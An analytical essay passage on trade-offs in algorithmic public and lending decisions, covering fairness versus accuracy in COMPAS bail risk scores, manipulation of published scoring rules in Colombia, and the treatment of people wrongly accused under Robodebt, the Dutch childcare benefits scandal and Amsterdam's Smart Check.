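If a court cares only about preventing crime, its best policy is to detain everyone above a single level of risk. Any further requirement may reduce how much crime the policy prevents, but can't increase it. To equalise false alarm rates between two groups, the court has to release some riskier people from one group or detain some safer people from the other. Using Florida data on COMPAS, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated in 2017 that violent crime by those released would be about 7% higher than under a single cutoff if a court equalised false alarm rates by race and detained the same number of people.

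The size of this loss depends on what the system is meant to achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues changed a health model's target from cost to illness. That change would have made the model less useful to a hospital that wanted to find expensive patients, but a hospital that wanted to find sick patients would have lost nothing, because cost was the wrong target for that purpose.

The loss from making decisions fairer is also measured against the best possible policy, which hardly anyone follows. In the bail simulation, the algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities compared with the judges' actual decisions. A lender whose formula wrongly penalises minority applicants for moving home can become both fairer and more profitable by correcting it. An organisation has to choose between fairness and profit only after it has fixed mistakes like that.

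### When people know the rules

People can change their behaviour, or their paperwork, to satisfy a published rule. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover documented this in Colombia, where households qualified for benefits if they scored low enough on a poverty index. After local officials received the formula, scores began to cluster just below the cutoff. The officials who ran the system had the formula and the opportunity to cheat, so keeping the formula from the public wouldn't have prevented this.

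In the loan example, suppose 800 applicants did not move and 6% of them will default, while 200 moved and 12% of them will default. The lender publishes its formula, and half of the movers give their old address. The default rate among applicants who appear not to have moved rises only to 6.7%, so a reported move still predicts a higher risk of default. But the deduction now applies only to the 100 movers who reported their move honestly.

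A lender therefore loses more by disclosing a rule when people can easily fake the inputs. An address is much easier to fake than a payment record from a credit bureau. An applicant who pays off debts to improve their score isn't cheating, because they have also become a safer borrower. Secrecy is easiest to defend for the patterns an agency uses to choose which files to check for fraud. The risk of manipulation couldn't justify secrecy in Robodebt, because the income figures came from employers and recipients couldn't have manipulated them.

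### Which losses were avoidable

Some of these conflicts are mathematical. Measures of fairness conflict when groups differ in how often their members default or reoffend. Noise added to hide one person in a group of 50 also makes the figures for that group less accurate. Every true answer about a model reveals something about it. Better engineering can reduce these losses but can't remove them, so somebody has to decide how much of each to accept.

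Such limits did not cause most of the harm in the Dutch and Australian cases. The Dutch tax office could have deleted the nationality records when it was supposed to, and asked parents to repay only the amount in dispute. The Australian government could have kept reviewing the 20,000 most suspicious files by hand. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money. It also noted that nobody knows how many of the later debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

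Amsterdam's case falls somewhere in between. Its threshold was a design error, as was its failure to check how the model treated parents. But even if the city had corrected both, it would still have had to choose between measures of fairness, using labels that it admitted were partly subjective.

### Can savings justify an indignity?

Governments routinely give up some of what dignity requires to save money. A welfare office could hire more staff to halve its waiting times and give each claimant an hour with a caseworker instead of ten minutes. No office can afford every such improvement, and it would be odd to say that an office wrongs everyone it keeps waiting.

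Accusing someone without evidence is different because, on the arguments from dignity set out earlier, a larger saving doesn't justify it. The Royal Commission wrote that Robodebt traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". If the scheme had earned A$565 million instead of losing it, the government would still have demanded money from people without showing that they owed it. The gain would have gone to taxpayers in general, and the people harmed couldn't reasonably have been expected to agree to that.

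Any system for recovering debts will sometimes accuse innocent people, because an agency that never risked a false accusation could never recover anything. But the agency can decide how to treat people it may be wrong about. It can check its evidence before it writes to them, give them a phone number, stop collecting while they dispute the debt, and ask for no more than they owe. These conditions cost money, and someone who counts only consequences could object that money from the debts might have paid for hospitals. A government can reasonably look for the cheapest way to meet the conditions, but it shouldn't drop them because a scheme would otherwise be unprofitable.

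By that standard, it matters where a saving comes from. Amsterdam hoped to save money by getting better at choosing whom to investigate, which is compatible with treating those people properly. Robodebt was supposed to save money by leaving out the checks, so the government couldn't have kept the checks and still saved as much as it projected.

Safeguards may not satisfy the people concerned. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in the use of AI in welfare decisions and didn't change their basic rejection of it. Their distrust also has causes older than AI. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded visits from a male friend, but she won in court.

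Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system would need much of the same personal data and would also make mistakes, but a mistake would usually mean that someone got a letter they didn't need.
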